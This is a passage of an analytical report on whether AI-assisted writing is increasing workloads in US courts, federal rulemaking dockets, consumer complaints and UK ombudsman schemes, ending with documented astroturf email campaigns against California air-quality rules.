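The higher dismissal rate also has weaknesses. *The New Pro Se* covers only finished cases, and many recent ones are still open. It also compares people who left a chatbot's style intact with everyone else, including people who carefully edited a chatbot's output. These careful users may do better than either figure suggests.

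### Which signs of overload have appeared

So far, pro se cases are producing much more activity without taking visibly longer.

| Pro se cases in federal courts | Before AI | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| New cases a year | 23,210 | 41,490 |
| Docket entries per case, first 180 days | 16.9 | 23.3 |
| Docket entries per court, first 180 days | about 1,030 a quarter | about 2,650 a quarter |
| Share resolved within 180 days | | no visible change |
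| Judges' dismissals, as a share of quick outcomes | 60% | 63% |

Entries per court were up 158 percent in the second quarter of 2025, the most alarming number in Shah and Levy. The number of cases had risen by almost 90 percent and the entries per case by 38 percent. The average increase in entries per court since late 2022 is much lower, at 64 percent. The growth is mostly in simple cases, where entries per case rose by almost half, while they hardly rose in complex ones.

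The 158 percent applies only to pro se cases, which are still about a sixth of the total. In cases where both sides had lawyers, entries rose from 18.2 to 22.5 per case. Multiplying these averages by the national case counts suggests that early docket entries in all civil cases grew by roughly 40 percent, and that about two-thirds of the additional entries came from cases with lawyers on both sides. The estimate is rough because the averages come from only 54 of the 94 federal districts. An entry in a pro se case may also take a judge longer, because judges must read pro se filings liberally.

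The rise in activity on both sides fits the contest model in which writing becomes easier for everyone at once. The rise is much smaller than the tenfold increase in pages in that model's example, but Shah and Levy counted entries, not pages. A 200-page motion and a two-page notice each count as one entry, so filings could have become much longer without affecting these figures.

Courts have kept up by resolving about twice as many pro se cases within 180 days, over 4,000 a quarter, up from about 2,000. Most cases still take longer than that. When the number of cases nearly doubles and the same share ends within 180 days, the number still open after 180 days nearly doubles too. The backlog of pro se cases has therefore probably grown, even if the typical plaintiff waits no longer.

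Either spare capacity or judges giving each case less attention, as in the queueing model, would explain the steady pace. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that over 60 percent of federal judges have used AI at least once, so AI may also have helped by letting judges read faster. Neither study of federal filings measures how carefully judges considered the cases. Hopeless cases could also be ending sooner while stronger ones last longer, leaving the overall pace unchanged.

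The figures on delay may also lag. Entries per case began to rise noticeably only in 2025, and most pro se cases from that year were probably still open when the data ended. If those cases take longer than older ones, the evidence will appear in 2026 and 2027.

The roughly 18,280 additional pro se cases a year average about four a week in each of the 94 districts. That is not overwhelming, but it is still a lot of work for a judge who already has a full docket, and Congress has added few judgeships since 1990.

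Shah and Levy are more worried about defendants, particularly federal agencies, which cannot easily hire more lawyers when more people sue them. They list immigration and benefits appeals among the categories that grew most. *The New Pro Se* found that the pro se share fell in both immigration and Social Security cases. Both could be right if the number of pro se cases rose but the number with lawyers rose faster. Lawsuits against agencies would then have increased even more than the pro se figures suggest.

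### State courts

State courts handle an estimated 20 million civil cases a year, about 80 times the federal total, and in three-quarters of them at least one side has no lawyer (Stanford University, 2026). Panellists at a Stanford conference covered by Saxena described judges with more than 100 cases on some mornings. Shah and Levy expect AI to affect state courts more than federal ones because the typical state filing fee is about half the federal $405 and state complaints have to meet a lower standard.

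Eviction and debt cases are another reason to expect more work. Many people without lawyers in state courts are defendants in these cases, and many lose by default because they never take part, which requires little of a judge's time. If a chatbot helps a tenant or debtor answer the lawsuit, the judge has to consider the dispute. This extra work would be a sign that the court was doing its job better.

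*Detection Objection*, a Stanford paper published in November 2026, contains the first measurements of AI use in state trial courts. *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, summarises the paper, which covers four courts. The share of complaints with signs of AI-assisted drafting in Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. The share in San Francisco was similar, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026). These figures exclude debt collection suits.

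The Stanford researchers tested AI detectors on filings in which judges had found invented citations, alongside a comparison group. AI had almost certainly helped to write the filings with invented citations. Pangram and another detector either missed the AI text or needed extensive tuning to recognise it. Depending on its settings, the same detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 percent of one set of Santa Clara complaints from 2026. The researchers therefore calibrated their estimate by measuring how many new complaints resembled the filings with invented citations more than they resembled filings from before ChatGPT.

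This should give a cautious estimate, but people whom judges catch with invented citations are probably careless users of AI. The method could miss complaints from people who edited the chatbot's draft, because those would look less like the careless users' filings. Silicon Valley may also have more AI users than other places. Still, the Stanford results give good reason to suspect that the 18 percent from federal courts is too low, since Shah and Levy used Pangram without this kind of calibration.

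Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) reports that in Santa Clara, the share of complaints from people without lawyers that showed signs of AI rose from 19 percent in 2024 to 72 percent in 2026. Among complaints from lawyers, the share was about a third. Since the overall share was only a little over a third, lawyers must have filed most of the complaints, including most of those with signs of AI.

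These percentages don't measure the volume of lawsuits. If the same people filed the same lawsuits but used AI to write them, the share written with AI could rise to 100 percent with no increase in the number of cases.

### Invented citations

Language models sometimes cite court cases that don't exist. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a worldwide database of rulings that address these fabricated citations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reported 712 such rulings, about 90 percent of them from 2025. DK Law's *AI Is Killing Court Cases Across America* later gave a count of more than 1,400, and attributed about three in five to people representing themselves.

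Part of the jump in 2025 may come from better record-keeping, because Charlotin started the database only in April of that year. The count includes only inventions that a judge noticed and wrote about, so the real total is higher by an unknown amount. But even a total several times higher would be a small fraction of the world's court filings.

Because some filings contain false citations, a careful judge now has reason to check the citations in every filing. AI also seems to increase the number of citations. In *The New Pro Se*, freely written complaints with signs of AI had about six citations per thousand words, compared with four in complaints from before ChatGPT. At those rates, a 5,000-word complaint would have about 30 citations to check instead of 20.

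Much of this work falls on the opposing lawyers. *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (Lee, 2026) reports that attorneys describe a wave of pro se suits against companies that manage mortgages, full of fabricated citations and arguments that courts have already rejected. Lawyers who defend these companies are not neutral, but they read the complaints closely.

Most people who file invented citations probably don't mean to deceive anyone. DK Law describes a woman named Silverberg, who could not afford a lawyer and used ChatGPT and Grok until a federal judge confronted her about cases that did not exist. "I didn't know AI could be wrong at first," she told Reuters. Someone who wanted to overwhelm a court would have good reason to avoid false citations, because they draw attention and discredit the rest of the document. False citations are also likely to become rarer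 as AI systems get better at checking sources, so a fall in their number would not mean that fewer people were using AI.

### What judges and court staff report

Patrick Schiltz, the chief judge of the federal trial court in Minnesota, has used the word "existential" in warning about AI-written filings. A staff attorney there told *The New York Times* that filings from people who were not prisoners had risen by about 50 percent since March 2025, a figure the Georgetown response quotes. A chief judge knows how much work is arriving and how many people there are to do it, so his warning deserves weight. But the federal data to the end of 2025 contain no sign that courts were failing to cope, so it is better read as a forecast.

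Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, also attributes part of the increase to AI. According to The Executive Brief's *AI is supercharging self-filed lawsuits, and courts are scrambling*, Braswell recognises chatbot prose and sometimes finds invented cases or quotations in it, but also sees better-drafted complaints. A clear complaint saves a judge time if the claim is valid, but good drafting can also make a hopeless claim harder to spot.

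Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor and co-author of the county study, told Focal News that AI could improve complaints from people who otherwise have little access to legal knowledge. He also worries about arguments that cite real cases but still shouldn't be relied on. A judge can check in a minute whether a case exists, but has to read it to find out whether it supports the argument. As invented cases become rarer, more of the checking will require this reading.

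Georgetown Law objects more broadly to the talk of burden, arguing that it blames people for using the only legal help they can afford. *GenAI revolutionizing court filings*, from NCSC, an organisation that supports state courts, gives the example of a homeowner in Arkansas who has paid a contractor $25,000 for a bathroom remodel that the contractor never did. From the homeowner's short request, a chatbot drafts a decent petition that needs only minor changes. A lawyer might cost too much to be worth hiring for that sum, so without AI the contractor might keep the money.

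A court that never heard from this homeowner had less work only because she gave up. Some of the recent increase must come from claims like hers, so it would be wrong to count all of it as damage. But there is little evidence that AI helps people get a remedy rather than just file a case. Wins remain very rare, and the growth in settlements is encouraging but ambiguous. The falling share of fee waivers also suggests that the newcomers are, on average, less poor than earlier pro se litigants. Still, the number of people with waivers rose by roughly 30 percent, so poorer litigants gained some access.

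### Many people acting separately

Very little in these records looks like an attempt to swamp a court. In *The New Pro Se*, 79 percent of the AI-flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70 percent of the other complaints. Shah and Levy's preliminary check of plaintiffs' last names also suggests that only a small part of the increase comes from existing litigants filing more often. Most of the growth comes from people who each bring one case, for their own reasons. The immigrants in Vermont came closest to acting together, but they shared only instructions and a complaint about delay.

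The studies were also unlikely to find organised filers, because the researchers left many of them out. Shah and Levy excluded mass litigation, such as thousands of claims over one faulty product. They also removed an anomaly in northern Florida, where the records contain 196,000 pro se filings for fiscal 2020, nearly five times the national total for 2025. Courts usually handle mass product claims by consolidating them before one judge, which works only when the cases have a lot in common. AI would make it easier to file cases that differ too much to be consolidated.

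The Stanford figures leave out debt collection. According to Georgetown Law, a handful of companies file most of the predatory suits in that area and hope to win by default. These companies already file in bulk and could use AI to file more. A wealthy company would have lawyers, so its suits would appear in the federal data as represented cases, and the growth in those cases has attracted much less attention.

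Filing fees would not stop such a company, since matching the entire national increase in pro se suits would cost it about $7.4 million a year in federal fees. It would have more trouble finding 18,280 plausible claims, and judges could punish it for inventing them. It could more easily file extra motions in its existing lawsuits, which requires no new claims and generally no new fees. If a company did this, the records would contain more entries per case in disputes between parties with lawyers. That number has risen, but the totals don't show whether one side is overwhelming the other with filings or both sides are writing more because it has become easier.

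## What public-comment and complaint records show

US agencies post most public comments on proposed rules on regulations.gov, along with the rules themselves. Researchers can therefore check how many comments arrived and whether the agency then changed the rule, which they can't do with letters to a senator. Ombudsmen, who investigate complaints about public bodies, publish totals but seldom the complaints themselves. Neither kind of record reliably shows whether a person or a language model wrote a comment or complaint.

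### Tens of thousands of comments on a tax rule

The fullest official account of AI-written comments is in *Tax Regulations*, which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor of federal agencies, published in July 2026. The audit covers how the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) make tax rules. Two proposals from 2023 drew exceptional numbers of comments, with 44,821 on reporting transactions in digital assets such as cryptocurrency and 29,989 on a tax credit for clean hydrogen.

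Most proposed tax rules draw very few comments. GAO picked ten proposals at random from the previous nine years. One of them, on religious exemptions from covering certain health services, drew 11,050 comments. None of the other nine drew more than 129, and the median for all ten was about 14.

Much of the hydrogen total came from templates that interest groups gave their members. Some commenters on digital assets said they had used AI, and others complained that AI-written submissions had "spammed" the agency and would drown out their own. IRS officials told the auditors that AI had increased both the number of comments and the work of handling them, because it words each person's comment differently even when the point is the same. This is the officials' judgment. The IRS cannot identify AI-written comments, and GAO did not estimate how many there were.

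The wording matters because staff save time by grouping duplicate comments. If reading and logging a comment takes five minutes, 44,821 comments take about 3,700 hours, or nearly two years of one person's work. If grouping software could cut the number to a tenth, as it did for the agency in Revesz's example, the job would take about nine weeks. If AI thoroughly reworded the comments, the software would find fewer duplicates and the time would rise back towards two years.

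In 2023 the rewording was not that thorough. The IRS has litigation-support software that finds near-duplicates, and GAO found that it helped with the digital-asset comments. Staff have used it on only about five proposed rules, partly because uploading the comments and setting up accounts can take longer than sorting by hand. Officials said that the volume had not substantially changed the timetable for either rule and that they had enough staff at the time. So in the clearest official case of AI adding to an agency's comments, the agency had extra work but was not overloaded.

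GAO still concluded that the IRS risked being unprepared for the next wave, and recommended that it adopt procedures for identifying, documenting and handling mass comments, including those written with AI. The Treasury refused, saying its existing guidelines reflect extensive experience with mass comments and are deliberately non-prescriptive. GAO answered that the IRS manual contains no specific guidance on mass comments, and in July it listed the recommendation as open.

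The Treasury has a reasonable point about flexibility. IRS officials told GAO that staff must consider every unique comment, whether or not AI wrote it, and after the Supreme Court's decision on the ozone plan no agency lawyer would want a policy that set AI-written comments aside. But GAO was asking for a more modest procedure, which could cover when staff should run the duplicate-finding software and how they should report the results. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, already suggests posting one example of a set of identical comments or reporting the total separately, and staff can do either without deciding whether AI wrote the comments.

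### Two specialist dockets

The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* found very little AI text at the Federal Communications Commission, the agency that received the disputed net neutrality comments of 2017. Two researchers at the institute, a think tank, ran all 144 comments from two of the commission's dockets through Pangram, the detector that Shah and Levy used on federal complaints. One docket concerned the replacement of old telephone networks and the other concerned satellite licensing. (The institute's post opens by announcing that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it from the researchers' prompts.)

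Pangram classified 131 comments as fully human, two as fully AI-generated, and the other 11 as containing some AI text. It also scored passages separately, flagging 4.6 percent in the telephone docket and 1.2 percent in the satellite docket.

One of the mixed comments came from Embratel, a satellite operator. The detector scored the first seven of the comment's 17 passages, on subjects such as foreign ownership and surety bonds, at 4 percent or less. It scored seven of the remaining ten above 50 percent, including a numbered list of proposals for reporting satellite positions. The institute interprets this to mean that lawyers wrote the parts that needed expertise and used AI for routine argument. That is plausible, but a detector may also give a high score to a numbered list that a lawyer wrote.

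The Stanford tests on court filings showed that Pangram can miss a lot of AI text, so the true share of comments containing AI text is probably higher. But even if Pangram missed as many comments as it caught, humans would have written more than four-fifths of the 144 without AI.

These results are compatible with GAO's. The commission's two dockets attracted mainly companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations, which have reputations to protect and can pay people to write. The digital-asset proposal attracted tens of thousands of comments, many presumably from individuals who owned cryptocurrency and were comfortable with new software. Court records from Santa Clara show a similar divide, with AI much more common in complaints from people without lawyers.

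If AI wrote even 5 percent of the digital-asset comments, that would be about 2,240 documents, more than 15 times the institute's whole sample. Most dockets are about the same size as the institute's two, so an average across all dockets would make AI look unimportant, even though the few agencies with a contentious rule could have a serious problem. The institute warns that flooding is more likely in mass-comment proceedings.

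### Half a million comments on federal grants

A larger wave of comments came in 2026, after the White House Office of Management and Budget proposed in May that political appointees review discretionary federal grants before agencies award them. The proposal had received 496,769 comments when the comment period closed on 13 July, according to the American Institute of Physics.

Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule*, used a language model to label the roughly 51,000 comments that were public by 9 July. About 94 percent opposed the rule. Form letters made up only 16 percent of all comments, but a single campaign supplied nearly nine in ten of the supportive ones. Only about one in eight opposing comments came from any campaign, and Marcum and Haddad conclude that opponents mostly wrote their own.

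Marcum and Haddad reached this conclusion by grouping near-identical texts, a method that AI undermines. Scientific societies had set up online platforms to help their members write comments. Marcum and Haddad do not say whether any of these platforms used AI, but if one did, its comments would all be worded differently, and the method would count each as independent. Many scientists had obvious reasons to oppose the rule, so the opposition was surely real, but the analysis can no longer establish how many people composed their own arguments.

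The same analysis is also evidence that AI can speed up reading. Marcum and Haddad published their labels, with an interactive dashboard, on the day the comment period closed. Reading all 496,769 comments by hand, at five minutes each, would keep about 90 people busy full-time until the rule's planned effective date of 1 October. But labelling a comment's position and topic is easier than answering its arguments, and a court will care about the answers. IRS lawyers told GAO that they would have to assess whether AI analysis of comments met the legal requirements, and in January 2026 the IRS had no AI tool for such analysis.

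### Whether numbers move agencies

A campaign that overwhelms a docket with comments gains little if officials ignore how many there are. Stuart Shapiro, a former budget office official who studies rulemaking, told STAT (*Flood of comments on White House grantmaking overhaul is largely negative*, 2026) that comment periods are "not a plebiscite" and that no administration would let the totals affect its final decision.

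Research mostly suggests that copied comments have little effect on final rules. Tran and colleagues excluded mass comments from their data because the literature they reviewed found little measurable influence from them. Yackee and co-authors, however, found that agencies respond to the number of comments as well as their content. Both findings could hold if officials notice when many different people raise a point but discount a thousand copies of one letter. AI would then help a campaign mainly by making copies look as if different people wrote them.

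*Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) examined 70,075 comments on 36 Environmental Protection Agency rulemakings between 2010 and 2022. Software first broke each proposed rule into separate obligations, such as a deadline, an emission limit or a duty to report. A language model then matched comments to the obligations they addressed, and the researchers checked whether those obligations changed in the final rule.

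Obligations changed 69 percent of the time when five or more commenters addressed them, and 51.5 percent of the time otherwise. About a third of the relevant comments were near-identical form letters, but counting each set of letters as one comment did not weaken the result.

Much of this apparent effect of comment volume may come from differences between rules. A controversial rule attracts more comments and also gets rewritten more, perhaps because of lawsuits or pressure from the White House. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule, the odds of a change were about one and a half times as high for the heavily discussed ones. The uncertainty range runs from slightly lower odds to almost three times as high, so the data are compatible with either no effect or a substantial one.

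Comments did not drive most changes. Roughly 6,300 of the 12,243 proposed obligations changed, but the model found comments on only 684 obligations, changed or unchanged. So at least about 89% of the changes were to obligations that no commenter in the sample had discussed, unless the model missed a great many matches.

Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation made no clear difference either. Obligations with at least one opponent changed 62 percent of the time and those with at least one supporter 68 percent, a gap that could be chance. Fan and Yao take this as evidence that agencies don't simply add up commenters' preferences. The evidence is weakened because they recorded only whether the text changed, not whether it changed in the way commenters wanted. An agency that tightened limits commenters supported and loosened limits they opposed could produce the same figures.

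Another limit matters more for AI. Over half of all comments to the agency consisted only of an attachment, which is how many companies and associations submit their detailed arguments. Fan and Yao recovered the text of 1,634 attachments from their 36 rulemakings, and the other 98 percent of their sample is text that people typed into the website. The study is therefore better evidence about comments from the general public than about a trade association's 80-page submission. Its data also end in 2022 and include no docket in which thousands of comments each make a different, specific objection, because nobody could afford to produce one then.

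### Substance and resources

Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency regulators, who said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. One would expect officials to say this, but it fits the legal test for a significant comment.

Agencies often discuss a comment without changing the rule in response. Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that agencies made no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. They often cited comments from well-resourced groups in order to reject the groups' requests. Love's explanation is that officials discuss such comments to protect the rule in court. If so, a detailed AI-written objection could take an agency days to address without influencing the outcome.

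Resources do seem to matter, although it is hard to say how. In the comments on AI policy that Tran and colleagues studied, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as individual companies did at equal length, and universities cited about eight times as much research. These results do not fit the explanation that businesses owe their influence on final rules to the evidence they supply, because their comments should then contain more evidence than other people's.

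Trade associations, which companies fund, cited legal sources more than three times as often as their members did, and government documents more than twice as often. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which a company asserts its position and its association supplies the law. Treating the two as separate kinds of commenter will therefore understate what industry as a whole submits to an agency. Companies can also influence an agency in meetings or through Congress, where they leave no citations to count.

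These figures exclude mass campaigns and comments shorter than two pages, so they describe the more serious comments in the docket. They also date from a time when finding sources took effort. A comment twice as long as another contained about 2.4 times as many citations. A language model with web search can add both length and references in minutes, so officials who treat references as a sign of substance will soon have to check, as judges do, whether the sources support the argument.

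Fan and Yao also compared organisations with individuals. When a heavily discussed obligation changed, the agency usually altered what companies had to do, whoever had commented. It only tidied the wording in 13 of the 70 cases where organisations supplied most of the comments, and in 2 of the other 45. This difference is weak evidence, because the researchers had to guess from a comment's title whether an organisation had sent it. Under a stricter way of guessing, organisations supplied most of the comments on only four of 111 heavily discussed obligations.

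Their broader argument is more persuasive. A 200-page proposal can contain hundreds of obligations, and someone who wants to change one must first find it, understand it and write an objection specific enough for the agency to act on. Companies pay lawyers to do this, which most residents near a chemical plant can't afford. Fan and Yao suggest that civic groups could use software like theirs to show people which deadlines and limits affect them. If AI does this well, money would give less of an advantage, and agencies would receive more comments that they must answer.

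### Complaints to a consumer regulator

The best measurements of AI text sent to any government body come from complaints about banks and lenders. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 687,241 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. It estimated what share of all the text a language model had written or substantially modified, which is easier than labelling each complaint because errors on single documents partly cancel out.

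The method gave a false reading of 1.5 percent for complaints filed before ChatGPT's release. The estimate was 15.3 percent by August 2023 and 17.7 percent a year later. Liang and colleagues suggest that growth slowed because most people who wanted to use AI for this had already started, or because newer models wrote text that was harder to detect. The steep rise in Santa Clara's courts between 2024 and 2026 suggests that a figure from 2024 is now much too low, though people who sue may use AI differently from people who complain about a bank.

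AI use was higher in cities than elsewhere (18.2 percent against 10.9) and slightly higher in areas where fewer people had degrees (19.9 percent against 17.4). The second difference is the opposite of the usual pattern for new technology, and is some evidence that people who find formal writing hard are among those who benefit.

As with the court complaints, the share of text written with AI doesn't show how many complaints AI has added. Many of these consumers would have complained without it, though their complaints would have been written less well. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) summarises research by Sang and Bae, who also found that consumers increasingly draft complaints with ChatGPT and that the language of these complaints is measurably different. Neither finding shows how many complaints exist only because AI made them easy to write.

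### Record demand at British ombudsmen

British ombudsmen, by contrast, have good figures on complaint volume but almost none on AI. The ombudsmen are free to use and usually take a case only after the public body has had a chance to put things right. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman (LGSCO) covers English councils. In July 2026, it reported 27,625 complaints for the year to March 2026 in *Devolution is a once-in-a-generation chance to fix broken public services*. Complaints rose 33 percent that year, after rising 16 percent the year before.

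Demand on other schemes grew too, according to *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape* (2025), a report from the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO). PHSO handles complaints about the health service in England and about UK government departments.

| Ombudsman | Cases, 2024–25 | Rise since 2022–23 | Share upheld | Average wait at assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary and Health Service | 9,692 | 25% | 75% | 67 days |
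| Local Government and Social Care | 12,611 | 25% | 83% | about 35 days |
| Housing | 7,082 | 42% | 71% | |
| Scotland | 3,065 | 39% | 86% | 25 days |
| Wales | 3,232 | 16% | | 28 days |
| Northern Ireland | 1,333 | 27% | | |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The Housing Ombudsman's figure counts cases decided and LGSCO's counts assessment decisions, so both depend partly on how much work staff completed. The Welsh and Northern Irish figures count complaints received.

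Growth then accelerated. PHSO passed 64 percent more complaints to investigation in 2025–26 than in 2022–23, according to a PHSO memorandum quoted by Beyond the Vote (2026), a website that tracks parliamentary papers. If this figure counts the same thing as the 25 percent in the table, complaints passed to investigation rose about 31 percent in the last year alone, close to the rise at LGSCO.

### AI or worse services

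LGSCO attributes its 33 percent increase to failing services and a loss of public confidence, and its announcement does not mention AI. Earlier, in January 2026, *News from the Ombudsman* said LGSCO was still working with PHSO to understand why demand was rising across the sector.

PHSO lists three causes: pressure on public services, greater public awareness of ombudsmen, and complainants' use of AI. PHSO and the ombudsman schemes for Scotland and Wales have noticed a significant increase in AI-written submissions, which can be longer, less specific to the case or inaccurate. But PHSO gives no percentages, describes the causes as "insufficiently understood" and has commissioned outside research. According to Beyond the Vote, it told MPs that service quality, trust and AI were all likely to be involved.

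LGSCO's figures imply about 20,800 complaints in 2024–25. Another 16 percent rise would have brought the total to about 24,100. The actual total was about 3,500 higher than that, so roughly half of the latest increase exceeds the earlier growth rate and needs a new explanation. AI is an obvious candidate, since far more people were using it. But services can also deteriorate suddenly, and AI may already have contributed to the earlier 16 percent rise, so AI could account for more or less than half of the latest increase.

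The pattern across services fits both explanations. Complaints rose in every area, as we would expect if complaining had become easier for everyone or if councils were short of money everywhere. They rose fastest for benefits and tax (65 percent), housing (46 percent) and children's services (41 percent), which easier writing alone would not explain. London boroughs had the steepest rise of any type of council, at 45 percent. This could be because London has a severe housing shortage or, if Britain resembles the United States, because people in cities use AI more.

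PHSO cites the high share of complaints upheld as a sign that the additional complaints have substance. This is weak evidence because an ombudsman investigates only some complaints. Local Government Lawyer's *Ombudsman calls devolution and reorganisation “once-in-a-generation” chance to fix public services* reports that LGSCO decided 22,006 complaints in 2025–26 and investigated 4,335 of them. If staff pick the most serious fifth, the upheld share could stay at 83 percent while the number of hopeless complaints doubled.

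The number of investigations has barely changed, although complaints rose by a third. LGSCO's *Ombudsman publishes Annual Report and Accounts 2024-25* gives 4,441 investigations for the previous year, possibly on a slightly wider definition. Either the additional complaints were mostly weak or premature, which would suggest AI use, or LGSCO lacked the staff to investigate more. The number of cases in which the council had already handled the complaint properly rose by 20 percent, which LGSCO reads as a sign that councils are improving. People using AI to appeal against fair answers would also raise this number, but it rose less than complaints did, so it gives little support to the idea that the additional complaints were weaker.

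The missing evidence would not be hard to collect. An ombudsman could take a random sample of complaints from each year since 2021, estimate how many show signs of AI, and compare how often staff found fault with the body complained about in those cases and in the rest. It would have to assess the whole sample fully, including complaints it would normally turn away.

Whatever the cause, PHSO has delays that do not appear in the federal court records. It had over 3,300 cases in its queue in the spring of 2026. It forecast that, without action, the queue would exceed 5,500 in 2026–27 and people would wait over a year for a caseworker to take up their complaint. On the figures above, roughly 12,700 complaints a year now reach that stage, so the forecast growth of 2,200 cases is about a sixth of a year's arrivals. When an office is already at capacity, AI could turn a stable queue into a growing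 one while accounting for only a minority of complaints. In the UK Parliament's transcript of a hearing with PHSO, an MP asked about people who give up because complaining takes too long. Their leaving would shorten the queue, but they may not be the people with the weakest complaints.

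## Documented campaigns and disputes

The number of complaints or comments doesn't show whether one organisation arranged them or thousands of people acted separately. Finding out requires tracing particular messages to whoever sent and paid for them. Journalists, prosecutors and opposing lawyers have done some of this tracing in the disputes below, two of which predate modern AI.

### Southern California's gas heater rules

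The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for about 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted on two rules for gas furnaces and water heaters that staff had been preparing for about two years. According to Legal Planet's *Why Did SoCal Air Regulators Reject Clean Air Rules?* (2025), the rules would have set manufacturers a target of 30 percent zero-emission sales in 2027, rising to 90 percent by 2036, and imposed surcharges on gas appliances sold beyond the targets. Staff estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths.

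The board usually gets a handful of comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. The *Los Angeles Times* traced them to CiviClick, a Washington, D.C. company that sells what it calls an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy. The investigation, which Government Technology reprinted as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, found that public affairs consultant Matt Klink had used CiviClick to run the campaign. Klink is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, a leading opponent of the rules. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid.

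CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told a trade magazine that the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its own database. If each sender wrote once, about 4 percent of those contacted responded. AP's *Southern California Air Regulators Reject Rules to Phase Out Gas Furnaces* puts the total at more than 30,000 written comments, so this campaign may have supplied up to two-thirds of them.

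Some of the emails looked suspicious to the district's staff. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that one email thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted. Several others came from a single CiviClick address but carried different people's names. The shared address does not by itself show that the emails were fake, because a platform that sends emails for its users may well send them all from one account.

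The district wrote to 172 of the people named on the comments and asked whether they had sent them. Of the five who answered, two said they had and three said they knew nothing about it. A Sierra Club campaigner later reached four more people on the list, and all four denied writing the comments, according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026).

These denials are good evidence that some of the emails were misattributed comments, filed under the names of people who had not approved them, but very poor evidence of how many were. Even if the five were a random sample, the true share of misattributed emails could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. They probably weren't random, since someone who learns of a forged letter has more reason to reply than someone who sent a real one and has forgotten it. The campaigner who found the other four also wanted the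 rules to pass. If the district had telephoned people chosen at random until it reached 100, it could have estimated the share to within about ten percentage points. In March 2026 Nastri told the board that staff were considering a "more aggressive" check.

CiviClick denies sending any email without consent or using AI in this campaign, although it sells a tool that asks supporters how an issue affects them and then writes a personal message for each of them. The *Los Angeles Times* wrote that it was unclear how the campaign had used AI, but the reprint's headline does not reflect that uncertainty. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the district examined the emails' language patterns and metadata and did not firmly conclude that AI had written them. So the best-known American example of an AI comment flood may not have involved AI-written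 comments.

The board rejected the rules seven to five and sent them back to a committee. People inside the agency told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision. Klink said in a sponsored article that the platform had "made the ultimate difference". Both had reasons to think so, because the staff had lost rules they had worked on for years and Klink had a service to promote.

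Board members gave other reasons. The majority argued that the switch would cost households and businesses too much (KVCR News, *AQMD rejects rules to phase out gas heaters, appliances*, 2025). One of them, V. Manuel Perez, repeated this in a statement three days later (Office of Supervisor V. Manuel Perez, *Supervisor V. Manuel Perez Stands with Local Policymakers in the Coachella Valley*, 2025). The day before the vote, the federal prosecutor for Los Angeles had threatened to sue if the rules passed, and LAist reported that some members cited this threat as a reason for voting no. Two Orange County members credited the 250 people who they said had spoken against the rules (Orange County Board of Supervisors, *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling*). The *Los Angeles Times* reported that about 250 people were at the meeting, but that speakers took both sides.

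Klink's own account also makes the emails look less decisive. He described them as part of a larger effort in which almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. Floodlight's *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California’s boldest clean-air plan in decades* reports that a coalition including the gas company had weakened and delayed the proposal before the final vote. Board members who are mayors, or who need mayors' support, would probably care more about opposition from almost 40 local governments than about a large number of emails.

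Even so, two members changing sides would have reversed the result, so even a small effect from the emails could have decided it. The board is also more like a legislature than a federal agency in that its members are elected or appointed politicians, who may care how many people object, whatever the law says about the substance of comments. They are unlikely to admit that an email count swayed them, so their stated reasons can't rule out that it did.

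If the five replies happened to be representative, about 8,000 of the emails were genuine, still thousands of times the board's usual number. A campaign with only those 8,000 emails might have had much the same effect. In that case, the forgeries would have seriously wronged the people named but not changed the vote.

Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that state lawmakers joined advocates in asking California's attorney general and several district attorneys to investigate. (Astroturfing means making a paid campaign look spontaneous.) Takemura found that no formal investigation had begun by about March 2026. Prosecutors could demand CiviClick's consent records, which would be far better evidence on the question of forgery than more emails to the people named.

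### Emails to Bay Area regulators

Similar reports came from the San Francisco Bay Area, where the regional air district had adopted a rule in 2023 requiring most owners who replace a gas water heater to buy one that emits no nitrogen oxides. The Common Sense Coalition, an industry association backed by the Bay Area Council, a business group, ran an email campaign there through Speak4, another platform that advertises AI. Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026) says the campaign privately emailed board members to demand studies of the economic effects of the district's rules. A watchdog group obtained 85 of the emails through a public records request. The *San Francisco Chronicle* confirmed that at least ten had been sent in people's names without their consent.

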